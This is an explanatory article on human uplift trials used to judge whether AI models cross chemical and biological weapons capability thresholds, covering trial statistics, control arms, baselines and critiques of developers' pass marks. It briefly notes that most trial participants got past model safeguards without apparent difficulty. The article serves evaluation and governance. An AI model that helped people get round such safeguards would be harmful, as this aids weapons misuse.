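# Human Uplift Trials and Capability Thresholds: How Results Are Measured, Reported and Judged

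## What capability thresholds and human uplift trials are

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer has promised in advance to put stronger safeguards in place. The most discussed thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons. One example is the ability to give serious help to someone without scientific training who wants to make such a weapon. A human uplift trial is an experiment, usually randomized, that measures whether a model gives people that sort of help. Some participants work on a task with the model, others work on it without the model, and the researchers compare how well the two groups do. The field calls the improvement "uplift". Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the term is a slight misnomer, because some of these studies find that people with AI do no better.

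### Frameworks and model reports

Developers set out their thresholds in documents generally called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models at the time. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. In each, the company describes the tests it plans to run and the protections it plans to add as its models become more capable, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's files. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, reports that at least 12 companies had a framework by November 2025 and that the number had more than doubled within the year.

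These are largely promises that companies make to themselves, and companies revise them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine AI companies on safety, found that the frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if they came near a red line. The frameworks still include the promise of stronger safeguards, but it depends on somebody deciding whether a given model has reached the threshold.

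The public learns of that decision from the model report (also called a system card or model card), which the developer publishes with the model. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for such reports (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), developers use them to present the results of dangerous-capability tests and cite those results to support claims about how risky the model is. A result can rule a capability out, by showing that the model lacks it, or rule it in, by showing that the model has it, but quite often it does neither.

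The Future of Life Institute collected developers' decisions on biology and chemistry for the flagship models of early 2026, and these varied widely. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its first threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability, short of "Critical". Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to an attack without protections, so it classed the unprotected model as high risk. With protections, it judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower". Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had reached the threshold for already known weapons, but applied the stronger safeguards anyway. It concluded that the model stayed below a separate threshold for novel weapons. Because Meta and Anthropic applied safeguards while still uncertain, readers cannot infer from a model's safeguards that anyone has shown it to be dangerous.

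### Three kinds of test

Most of the evidence in a model report comes from three kinds of test. In a benchmark, the model works alone through a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the testers compare its score with a pass mark or human experts' scores. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 included one with 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. Some newer benchmarks let the model act as an agent, using software tools over many steps, but still without a human user. In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length, following up wherever they like, and judge how much its answers would help an attacker. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic used nine experts in biology and two in chemistry.

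A human uplift trial compares what people accomplish with a model to what similar people accomplish without it. Benchmarks and red-teaming lack this comparison. Paskov and colleagues argue that benchmarks, which often leave out the user altogether, are poor predictors of a system's effects in the world, and that red-teaming involves people but usually lacks the controlled structure needed to isolate the model's contribution. A virologist can report that a model's advice was sound, but can't observe how far a beginner would have got with a search engine.

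### An invented trial, from assignment to result

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model helps beginners plan difficult laboratory work. In this invented example, the developer recruits 40 adults with no training in biology and gives them two days to write a plan for a harmless project that stands in for a dangerous one. A computer randomly assigns 20 of them to the treatment arm (group), which gets the internet plus the model with its safeguards off. The other 20 form the control arm, which gets the internet alone.

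Trials assign participants to groups at random because, if people chose for themselves, those already good with computers might be more likely to choose the model. The developer could then not separate their skill from the model's help. Randomly assigned groups still differ somewhat, but only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how much chance differences are likely to affect the result.

Graders who do not know which arm a plan came from mark each one out of 100.

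| Arm | People | Average score | Standard deviation | Standard error of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment (model and internet) | 20 | 52 | 20 | 4.5 |
| Control (internet only) | 20 | 40 | 20 | 4.5 |

The mean score is 52 in the treatment arm and 40 in the control arm, a difference of 12 points. The uplift ratio, which is the treatment mean divided by the control mean, is 52/40, or 1.3.

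Whether another 40 people would produce the same 12 points depends partly on how much individuals differ. The standard deviation measures this as, roughly, the typical distance between one person's score and the average of the arm. With a standard deviation of 20 and scores in the usual bell shape, about two-thirds of the control arm would score between 20 and 60. When people vary that much, two or three unusually able beginners who happen to fall into one arm can shift its average noticeably.

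The standard error is the typical size of such shifts if the developer reran the whole trial many times with fresh participants. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people in the arm, which here is 20/√20, or about 4.5 points. The difference between two averages has a larger standard error, √(4.5² + 4.5²), or about 6.3 points, because chance affects both arms. Because of the square root, the developer needs four times as many people to halve the standard error.

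For a trial of this size, the 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the result, from roughly −1 to 25 points. If the trial were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true difference. These data are therefore compatible with a model that is no use to beginners and also with one that raises their scores by half.

Researchers often also report a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the model made no difference. In the invented trial it is about 0.065. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is slightly too high. The p-value is not the probability that the model does not help, because the calculation already assumes this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports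 a laboratory trial in which 5.2% of the people with AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet completed the full set of tasks, with a p-value of 0.759. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in four.

A trial's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real, with "detect" normally meaning a significant result. It is best worked out before anyone is recruited. If the invented model truly adds 12 points, a trial with 20 people in each arm has a power of a little under one half. Raising the power to 80%, a customary target, would take about 45 people in each arm.

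Suppose the developer's framework had set the threshold at a gain of 20 points. The developer could truthfully write in its model report that it found no statistically significant uplift. But the confidence interval includes zero and extends to 25 points, so the trial has neither established nor ruled out a gain beyond the threshold.

### Why developers turned to trials

For some years, a developer could use benchmarks alone to argue that a model was not dangerous. A model that fails exam questions in virology is unlikely to teach the subject well, so a low score was strong evidence against danger. Models then stopped failing these tests. Bryce Cai, who works on such tests at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, reported in a published talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025), that OpenAI's GPT-4o had matched the median virologist at troubleshooting experiments in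 the virologist's own narrow field. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was beating 94% of the virologists, according to the AI evaluation organization METR (2026). By the end of that year, many biology benchmarks were close to saturated, with scores so near the top that the tests could barely measure further progress.

A high benchmark score is much harder to interpret than a low one. The model may know the answer, but a beginner may not know what to ask or may be unable to tell a good answer from a confident wrong one. Some of the work is also hands-on. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 paper, describes the skill needed to carry out complex procedures as one of the main barriers between novices and a biological weapon. Once models scored highly, benchmarks could no longer rule out danger, but they could not establish it either.

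Trials address that gap directly, but their results so far depend on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found substantial uplift over the internet alone on problems that participants solve at a computer. The laboratory trial with the p-value of 0.759 found no significant difference in how many people completed the work.

### How few developers report one

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for human uplift trials at seven developers and found one, at Anthropic, which had compared small groups of people drafting weapons-acquisition plans with and without its model Claude. It found none at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The newest edition of the institute's index covers nine developers, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, and reports no trials for their current flagship models.

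The drop from one to zero means less than it seems to, because the Future of Life Institute counts only trials on the current flagship, and companies replace their flagships every few months. Anthropic had run trials on Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of the model in the index, Opus 4.7. Its general risk assessment process still included uplift trials, but for Opus 4.7 it relied on red-teaming, agent tasks and question sets. The index records no trial for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but elsewhere it lists preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial as evidence on that model. That trial had tested the older Gemini 2.5 Pro along with other models. Whether it counts for Gemini 3.1 Pro depends on how far a result for one model applies to its successor.

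Some trials also go unreported. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies in biology and other fields. Three of the 16 studies discussed were never expected to be made public, for reasons of security or commercial secrecy. Time is probably another obstacle. The laboratory trial gave its 153 participants eight weeks, while McCaslin and colleagues observe that developers write their model reports on aggressive commercial schedules. A company that waited for a trial of that length on every new model would have to delay each release by two months or more, or publish results for a model it had already replaced.

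Readers therefore mostly get a verdict supported by benchmark scores and red-teamers' opinions, and occasionally by a trial. Even published trials often omit key details of method because researchers fear helping an attacker. If the company reported only "no significant uplift" from the invented trial, outsiders could not tell that each arm had 20 people, or that a gain well above the threshold remained possible. What would a reader need to know to believe a developer's claim that a model has or has not crossed a threshold?

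## Who and what an uplift trial compares

Uplift is the causal effect of a model on how well a group of people perform a task. It is the difference between what they would achieve with the model and what the same people would achieve without it, at the same time and with the same other tools. Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's score with the model and Y(0) for their score without it. That person's uplift is Y(1) − Y(0), and a trial is meant to estimate the group's average uplift.

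Nobody can observe one person's scores both with and without the model, since a beginner who has finished a task with the model's help is no longer a beginner at that task. Random assignment gets around this by using the control arm's average to estimate what the treatment arm would have scored without the model. Paskov and colleagues point out that this works only if everyone in the treatment arm gets the same treatment, the alternative is well defined, and one person's assignment does not affect another person's result. These conditions are harder to guarantee when the treatment is a chatbot, because its maker keeps updating it and the control arm can use it at home.

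*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting ways organizations use the word "uplift". RAND, a US research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute used it to mean help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant one model version's improvement over another, which involves no human participants.

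### How the task and the time allowed change the result

The same models can show large uplift on one task and none on another. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, beginners with AI averaged 0.413 (out of 1) on a test about human pathogens, against 0.104 for those without. On a long virology design exercise, the AI group averaged 0.534, slightly below the control arm's 0.582. The researchers suspect that AI gave no advantage there because they had given participants the published paper on which the exercise was based, so nobody had to search for it. The exercise can't confirm this, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But the explanation is plausible, and it would apply to any trial that gives both arms the information that is hardest to find.

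The time participants are given matters in a similar way. In the small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, three of the five people with AI finished the procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the counts were four and three. The gap fell from 40 percentage points to 20, although with five people in each arm, either gap could easily be due to chance. If most of the control arm can finish a task, a trial cannot show much uplift on it, however good the model is.

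The Los Alamos researchers conclude that uplift is poorly defined until somebody states a threat model, meaning a description of the attacker, the attacker's aims and the resources available. For one kind of attacker the right outcome might be whether the person finishes at all, and for another it might be how much the person produces. (Whether the tasks resemble real weapon-making is a further problem.)

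### What the control arm may use

Some trials give the control arm the internet without AI. Others provide human experts or alternative software, according to Paskov and colleagues. A developer could also give the control arm an earlier AI model. The first row of the table shows the invented trial of 40 beginners, and the other two rows show the same trial with different invented control arms.

| Control arm has | Control average | Average with the new model | Difference | Uplift ratio | What the trial measures |
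| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet without AI | 40 | 52 | 12 | 1.30 | Total uplift over pre-AI tools |
| Today's internet, including AI answers | 46 | 52 | 6 | 1.13 | Added uplift over ordinary searching |
| Last year's model and the internet | 50 | 52 | 2 | 1.04 | Added uplift over the previous release |

All three differences are correct, but if a developer reports "an uplift of 2 points" without describing the control arm, readers learn almost nothing about how much a beginner could now do.

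The middle row is a problem because a trial can end up there without anyone choosing it. Suppose the developer ran the trial when search engines returned only links, and runs it again a year later with the same model and equally able beginners. Search engines now show an AI-written answer above the links, so the control arm averages 46 instead of 40. The treatment arm still averages 52, because its model was already better than the one behind the search page. Measured uplift has fallen by half although the model's ability hasn't changed, so someone who saw only the two results might think the model had become safer.

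Researchers try to prevent this by keeping the control arm from using AI online. The beginners in the computer-based trial had to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. The eight-week laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, blocked AI summaries and all known AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network. McCaslin and colleagues cite Anthropic's attempt to limit a control arm to "2023 level online resources", and warn that such a condition leaves the designer many choices and may not reproduce the intended baseline. Filters also can't easily remove web pages written with a chatbot.

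### Stand-ins for attackers

Researchers cannot recruit bioterrorists for a study, so every misuse trial uses substitutes. The Los Alamos pilot used employees of a national laboratory who had never done laboratory biology. In the laboratory trial, 81% of the participants were undergraduates and half studied biological sciences, though none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The computer-based trial had 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with technical backgrounds, some of whom had already helped test AI models.

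Trial participants differ from attackers in what they want and what they risk. A student on an hourly wage may give up on a frustrating task that an attacker would pursue for months, but the student may also be brighter and better organized than most attackers. The bias could go either way, and the trial cannot measure it. Paskov and colleagues also note that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behavior, whereas a trial estimates the typical effect. A model that greatly helped only five out of 100 beginners might show a modest average uplift and still be dangerous.

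Uplift also varies with a person's skill in using AI. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone who had never used AI tools, but possibly a lot for the same person six months later. In the computer-based trial, models working alone scored 0.492 on a molecular biology test and beginners using models scored 0.253, which supports the idea that people leave much of a model's ability unused. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, beginners with AI scored higher than the best model alone, at 0.278 against 0.211.

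The laboratory trial gives less support to the idea that practice alone is enough. Its organizers gave all participants four hours of AI training before assigning them to arms, so that the training could not explain a difference between the arms. Use of the models then varied from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments) per person, and 40% of the treatment arm never uploaded an image. But heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task for which the researchers tested this. That comparison was not randomized, and people who were struggling may have asked the models for more help.

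Another practitioner complained that studies confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use the same model after several more years of practice. A trial measures current use, but a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, also needs to know how well people would use it later, because the developer cannot take the files back.

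### What the treatment arm receives

A trial needs to define "access to the model" as carefully as it defines the control arm. The laboratory trial ran with the AI companies' safety classifiers (filters that screen requests and answers) off, while the computer-based trial left the safeguards on. A trial with safeguards off comes closer to measuring the ability that a capability threshold describes, while one with safeguards on comes closer to measuring what the released product would give a member of the public. The two results may not differ much if the safeguards are weak, and 89.6% of the people with AI in the computer-based trial gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

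Both trials also offered models from several companies at once. The paper on the computer-based trial defends this as realistic, since an attacker could check one model's answer against another's. But neither trial's result can be attributed to any one model, while each developer's threshold applies to its own models.

The models available to participants can also change during a trial. The laboratory trial began in late June 2025. Participants got GPT-5 six weeks later, and Claude Opus 4.1 at the start of the final week. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the computer-based trial, where 11% of participants used it and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. Those changes were announced, but a model can also change while keeping the same name. One practitioner described a model that began refusing more requests after such an update, which left the research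 team without access to the earlier version.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish two cases. If a system update reaches everyone in the treatment arm at once, the comparison between arms can remain valid, but the trial measures the effect of a system that changes over a period of weeks. If some participants get the new version while others still use the old one, they no longer all receive the same treatment, and the causal estimate itself is in doubt.

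### Secret use and expectations

Participants in the control arm of an uplift trial can get the treatment more easily than those in most drug trials, because they can open a chatbot on a phone. If a fraction *c* of the control arm secretly uses AI and gains as much from it as the treatment arm does, the measured difference shrinks to (1 − *c*) times the true one. With a true gain of 12 points and a quarter of the control arm cheating, the measured gain would be 9. Such cheating makes a model look less helpful than it is, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

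In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm admitted using AI, in no more than a quarter of their sessions. Even if those four had gained the full benefit, the measured difference between the arms would have been only about a twentieth smaller than the true one, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. The count of four relies on honest answers, but the organizers had also supplied the computers, blocked messaging and put the two arms in separate rooms. Separate rooms also guard against spillover, in which people with AI pass its advice to people without it. In the computer-based trial, the researchers logged all use of AI on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They argue that most participants on the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they worked in person for an hourly wage with no bonus for high scores. That is reasonable,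 but people with no stake in the result are also less like attackers.

Researchers also cannot hide from participants which arm they are in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. People who receive one may try harder because they expect to succeed, and people who don't may feel short-changed. The laboratory trial blinded its assessors and statisticians to who had AI, and mixed the samples from both arms before grading. This protects the grading but does nothing about participants' expectations. Between weeks 2 and 8, the control arm grew more convinced that AI would have helped, while the people who had it came to think it was helping less.

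Whether participants' expectation that the AI will help counts as an error depends on the trial's purpose. It distorts an estimate of what the model's answers contribute by themselves. But a real attacker would also know that an AI was helping, and if that confidence keeps the attacker going, it is part of the danger.

### What sixteen practitioners reported

Most of these difficulties came up in interviews Paskov and colleagues held in July and August 2025. They approached 53 people with experience of uplift studies, and 16 agreed to talk. Seven of the 16 worked at independent research institutions, six at universities and only one at an AI company, so the sample includes almost no one who runs a developer's own trials.

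The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomized trials. Six studies concerned biology, and seven concerned some form of misuse. They ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The researchers sorted what they heard into nine challenges and asked which kind of validity each one threatens. Construct validity here is whether the treatment and control arm, as well as the test, correspond to what the study is supposed to be about. Internal validity is whether the trial identifies a causal effect, and external validity is whether that effect carries over to other people, settings and times.

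| Challenge | Validity threatened | How new it is | Main remedies proposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks cover only some routes to a goal | Construct | Familiar | Shared libraries of tasks |
| Choosing a control arm | Construct | Usual fixes fall short | Agreed conventions, stated openly |
| Recruiting the right people | External | Familiar | Staggered product launches used as natural experiments |
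| Uneven and growing AI skill | Internal, external | Usual fixes fall short | Measuring skill, training, balancing the arms |
| Models that change mid-study | Construct, internal | New with language models | Fixed versions for the length of the study |
| Spillover and secret use | Internal | Usual fixes fall short | Monitoring, separation, amnesties for those who confess |
| Participants' expectations | Internal, external | Usual fixes fall short | Blinded assessors, analysis afterwards |
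| Secrecy about methods | External | Familiar | Advisory boards, fuller reports for restricted readers |
| Applying results to other models and times | External | Familiar | Explicit baselines, evidence from several studies |

The practitioners also suggested testing a study on AI agents before recruiting people, which could expose badly designed tasks cheaply. Several of the remedies are beyond any single research team, because only the company that runs a model can guarantee to keep one version available for three months, and a convention about control arms helps only if many teams adopt it. The remedies also conflict, since short, closely supervised sessions prevent cheating but are less like how people really use AI.

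The researchers acknowledge that the classification is their own judgment. It leaves out the fourth category in the scheme they borrowed, statistical conclusion validity, which covers whether the numbers support the claim. They omitted it because the practitioners complained about defining, identifying and generalizing effects, not about estimating them. That describes the interviews fairly, but a lack of complaints about estimation is weak evidence that the statistics are sound. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* keeps the category and lists underpowered designs among the threats, and the laboratory trial's researchers call their own trial underpowered. The table therefore omits sample size, which may be the most common reason for an unclear result.

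### When the baseline moves

Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control arm, which belongs to one study, from the baseline, the reference point people use to compare results between studies and over time. Much of the dispute about uplift concerns the baseline. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether "marginal risk" means the risk a model adds to a world without modern AI or to one that already has the riskiest existing models.

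Suppose the developer in the invented example keeps its 20-point threshold but compares each new model only with the previous one. Beginners average 40 without AI, and 46, 52, 58 and 64 with four successive models. Each model adds only 6 points, well below the threshold, but with the fourth, beginners score 24 points more than without AI. Critics call this the "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that fails to notice slowly warming water. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that a series of small increases could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology without anyone intending it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that organizations have no common baseline, which makes such a rise harder to detect.

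A company can compare its new model with competitors' models as well as with its own earlier ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred in their frameworks to risk relative to competitors' models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how this could lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to. For open-weight models, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with earlier releases a "slippery slope", since nobody can withdraw the earlier release if it turns out to have been a mistake.

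The reply is that risk is always relative to what people already have. If an attacker can download an equally capable model for free, restricting access to a new one prevents very little harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made marginal risk central to the debate about open models, and they allow comparison with hypothetical baselines as well as the status quo. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes the same view of a model that only reproduces what is already cheap and accessible, but it criticizes most evaluations for still not testing systematically against such alternatives. Williams and colleagues criticize comparisons with competitors, but they think marginal risk is generally sensible to measure, and easier to measure than absolute risk.

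Other industries also use relative standards, such as the principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Repeated use of that principle cannot make travel more dangerous because it permits no increase in risk, but a rule that permits a small increase each time can raise risk without limit.

The reply is a good argument about whether to restrict one particular model, but it does not show that the model is below a capability threshold. A threshold defined as serious help to an untrained person describes what that person can do with the model, and the help is just as serious if a rival model also gives it. Total uplift therefore fits such a threshold better, unless the developer has said in advance that the threshold means something else. A trial with three arms (no AI, existing AI and the new model) would measure both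 total and added uplift, with about 50% more participants than a two-arm trial. However, the arm without AI will get harder to assemble every year, as more of the web is written with AI and more beginners have already learned from it.

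## How a capability threshold becomes a number

A trial produces a score, but developers write their capability thresholds in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has two chemical and biological weapons thresholds, which the company's model reports call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use known weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

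Anthropic explains CB-2 in much more detail than CB-1. Its footnotes to CB-2 describe the team (for example, one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities), put the number of specialists in the hundreds, and set the harm at the level of COVID-19 or worse. They also define the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. For CB-1, Anthropic gives one example, that an undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic technical background. The policy does not specify how much help is "significant" or what probability amounts to a "serious potential". Readers cannot tell, for instance, whether doubling a beginner's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million would count.

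The loose wording has already caused trouble with CB-2, which originally depended on whether a model could "significantly help" attackers, a phrase CB-1 still contains. In April 2026 Anthropic conceded, in the model report for Claude Mythos Preview, that on a very literal reading many models already did so by making people more productive. It had meant something closer to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and in May it revised the threshold to fit that danger. The new version requires more ability, since the model must now replace a specialist, but less harm, since the old version required damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

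Other developers' thresholds have similar gaps. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its High threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what novices could have done anyway. OpenAI named the tools of 2021 as the baseline but put no number on "meaningful". The same model could show more uplift against OpenAI's baseline than against Anthropic's, because only OpenAI's predates ChatGPT. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 set its first threshold at uplift to actors with low to medium resources that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale".

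### From words to a pass mark

To turn phrases like these into a pass-or-fail test, a developer has to choose a threat model, a task, a rubric (the marking scheme) and a pass mark. Anthropic's 2025 weapons-acquisition trial involved all four choices.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a threat model that concentrates on biological weapons with the largest consequences, such as pandemics, and on attackers who need help through a long series of difficult steps. No trial can let participants make such a weapon, so they had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans with a detailed rubric, which Anthropic has not published. The threshold covers both obtaining a weapon and using it, but the rubric assessed steps towards acquisition.

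Anthropic set two thresholds for the uplift ratio. It wrote that its threat analysis indicated a ratio of 5 or more, "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8", would create significant additional risk, and a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. The report contains no further derivation of either figure.

A pass mark is hard to interpret without the rubric used for scoring. In February 2025 Anthropic reported a ratio of about 2.1 for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three months later it scored the same model at 1.53 under an updated rubric, but left the pass marks unchanged. Opus 4 scored 2.53 under the new rubric. If its score under the old rubric had been higher in the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5, well above the lower pass mark. The proportion might not have held, but a change of rubric can clearly matter as much as a change of model.

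### Where the 5 and the 2.8 came from

Anthropic published both figures before the Opus 4 trial, in the report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The report also gave a simpler threshold, which Anthropic said it had pre-registered. An average score of 80% in the treatment arm would indicate that the model had the dangerous capability, while scores below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. The ratios came from "further threat analysis" of a "real-world" uplift trial, but Anthropic then applied them to a different kind of experiment, in which people wrote plans.

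A ratio makes sense in the real-world case. Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm done by a success. If a model makes success 5 times as likely, expected harm is also 5 times as high, as long as the number of attempts and the harm per success stay the same.

A written plan that scores 60% is not twice as likely to work as one that scores 30% if both contain a critical failure, an error that would by itself stop the plan from working. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial made at least one such error, so the ratio of 2.53 is a ratio of partial credit. If Anthropic had counted only plans without critical failures, both arms would have scored zero.

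Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are "substantially weaker proxies" for real attempts, which also require hands-on skill, materials and persistence, but said it adopted similar bars to be conservative. That reasoning holds if the ratio on paper is always larger than the ratio in real attempts, since a low result on paper would then guarantee a low one in practice. However, the ratio on paper can also be smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises beginners' real chance of success from 1% to 6% and their average mark for a written plan from 25% to 65%. The ratio is 6 in real attempts and 2.6 on paper, so the model would pass as an acceptable risk even though it exceeded the upper bar in the setting for which Anthropic derived it.

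Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. Neither report includes that model, so outsiders cannot check whether the threshold should have been 2 or 4 instead of 2.8.

### The ceiling on a ratio

The control arm in the Opus 4 trial averaged 25%. If scores cannot exceed 100%, the highest possible ratio is 100/25, or 4, so no model could have reached the bar of 5. In general, this maximum is 100 divided by the control arm's average, so it falls as the control arm improves.

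| Control average | Example | Highest possible ratio | Score needed for 2.8 | Score needed for 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Invented | 5.0 | 56% | 100% |
| 25% | Opus 4 trial | 4.0 | 70% | 125% |
| 27% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial with Anthropic staff | 3.7 | 76% | 135% |
| 36% | Invented | 2.8 | 101% | 180% |
| 40% | The invented trial of 40 beginners | 2.5 | 112% | 200% |

The last two rows are more worrying because once a control arm averages 36% or more, even perfect plans give a ratio below 2.8. Every model would then count as an acceptable risk, however capable. A control arm could reach that level merely because the web had filled up with good AI-written explanations.

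In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether the bar of 5 meant that participants needed to score 125%. They said this could make sense if scores had no upper limit, but noted that Anthropic had not stated the range. They also found it unclear where the bars came from. Developers can reasonably withhold a rubric that would help an attacker, but they could publish the maximum score without that risk.

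The scores probably have a fixed maximum, since Anthropic gave its results as percentages, treated 80% as a mark of dangerous ability, and singled out one participant's 91% as high. Anthropic says that it measures success against the tools of 2023, so a ratio of 5 would become reachable if people with only those tools would have scored 20% or less. But it calculated the published ratios from the control arm that it ran.

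Anthropic did not define "raw uplift" in the phrase "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8", which may explain how a model could reach the upper bar. If it means the difference between the arms, a control arm at 25% would again require a treatment arm above 100%, namely 105%. If it means the treatment arm's own score, the bar is the same as the pre-registered 80%, which a model can reach. The upper bar would then be 80% and the lower one 70% (2.8 times 25%), so the range between "acceptable" and "significant additional risk" would be only 10 points wide, in a trial whose reported margins were about 13 points on each arm.

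### Ratio, difference and odds ratio

Part of the problem is the choice of a ratio, since a developer could also use the percentage-point difference or the odds ratio. The odds ratio compares odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 75% means odds of 3. Each of the three invented models in the table comes out as the most dangerous on a different measure.

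| Model | Control arm succeeds | Treatment arm succeeds | Uplift ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2% | 10% | 5.0 | 8 points | 5.4 |
| B | 30% | 75% | 2.5 | 45 points | 7.0 |
| C | 60% | 95% | 1.6 | 35 points | 12.7 |

Model A multiplies the success rate the most, but among 100 attackers it adds only 8 successes, while B adds 45. Somebody worried about the number of successful attacks should therefore prefer the difference in success rates. That difference must be measured on a realistic task, because 45 extra successes at an easy exercise do not mean 45 extra attacks. C has the highest odds ratio because it cuts the failure rate from 40% to 5%. The odds ratio has no ceiling, since the odds grow without limit as success approaches 100%. People tend to misread C's odds ratio of 12.7 as meaning that C makes success 12.7 times as likely.

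The choice of ratio could have changed whether Opus 4 appeared to cross a threshold of 5×. Treating the average marks of 25% and 63% as success rates gives an odds ratio of about 5.1, just over the threshold, while the ordinary ratio is 2.53, about half the threshold. Average marks are not really success rates, and Anthropic never proposed an odds ratio, but a threshold written only as "5×" is ambiguous unless the developer states what is being multiplied.

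A ratio is also unstable when the control arm scores near zero. In a trial with 20 people in each arm and five successes in the treatment arm, the ratio is 5 if one person in the control arm succeeds, 2.5 if two do, and undefined if nobody does. The second control success moves the result from Anthropic's upper bar to below its lower one, while the difference in success rates falls only from 20 percentage points to 15. Real control arms do score this low, as in the eight-week laboratory trial, where the rate was 6.6%.

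Partial credit keeps the control arm's score away from zero, which is a good reason to use a rubric. But it also creates the ceiling and makes scores a weaker indicator of success. No measure avoids every problem, but a developer that publishes both arms' averages, as Anthropic did, at least lets readers calculate all three.

### Bars that changed between reports

A pass mark is more convincing if the developer fixed it before seeing the scores. Anthropic says it did this with the 80% bar, but its report cites no public record that outsiders could check. The February report gives no date for the "further threat analysis" behind the ratios. Those ratios had been public for three months by the time of the Opus 4 results, so Anthropic could not have chosen them to suit that model. However, it did change the rubric after publishing the ratios.

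| Anthropic model report | What the bar measured | Bar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Average score with the model | 80% |
| | Uplift ratio | 2.8 and 5 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Uplift ratio, or "raw uplift" | 2.8 and 5, or 0.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Critical failures with the model | Fewer than 1.8 out of 18 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | No trial | None |

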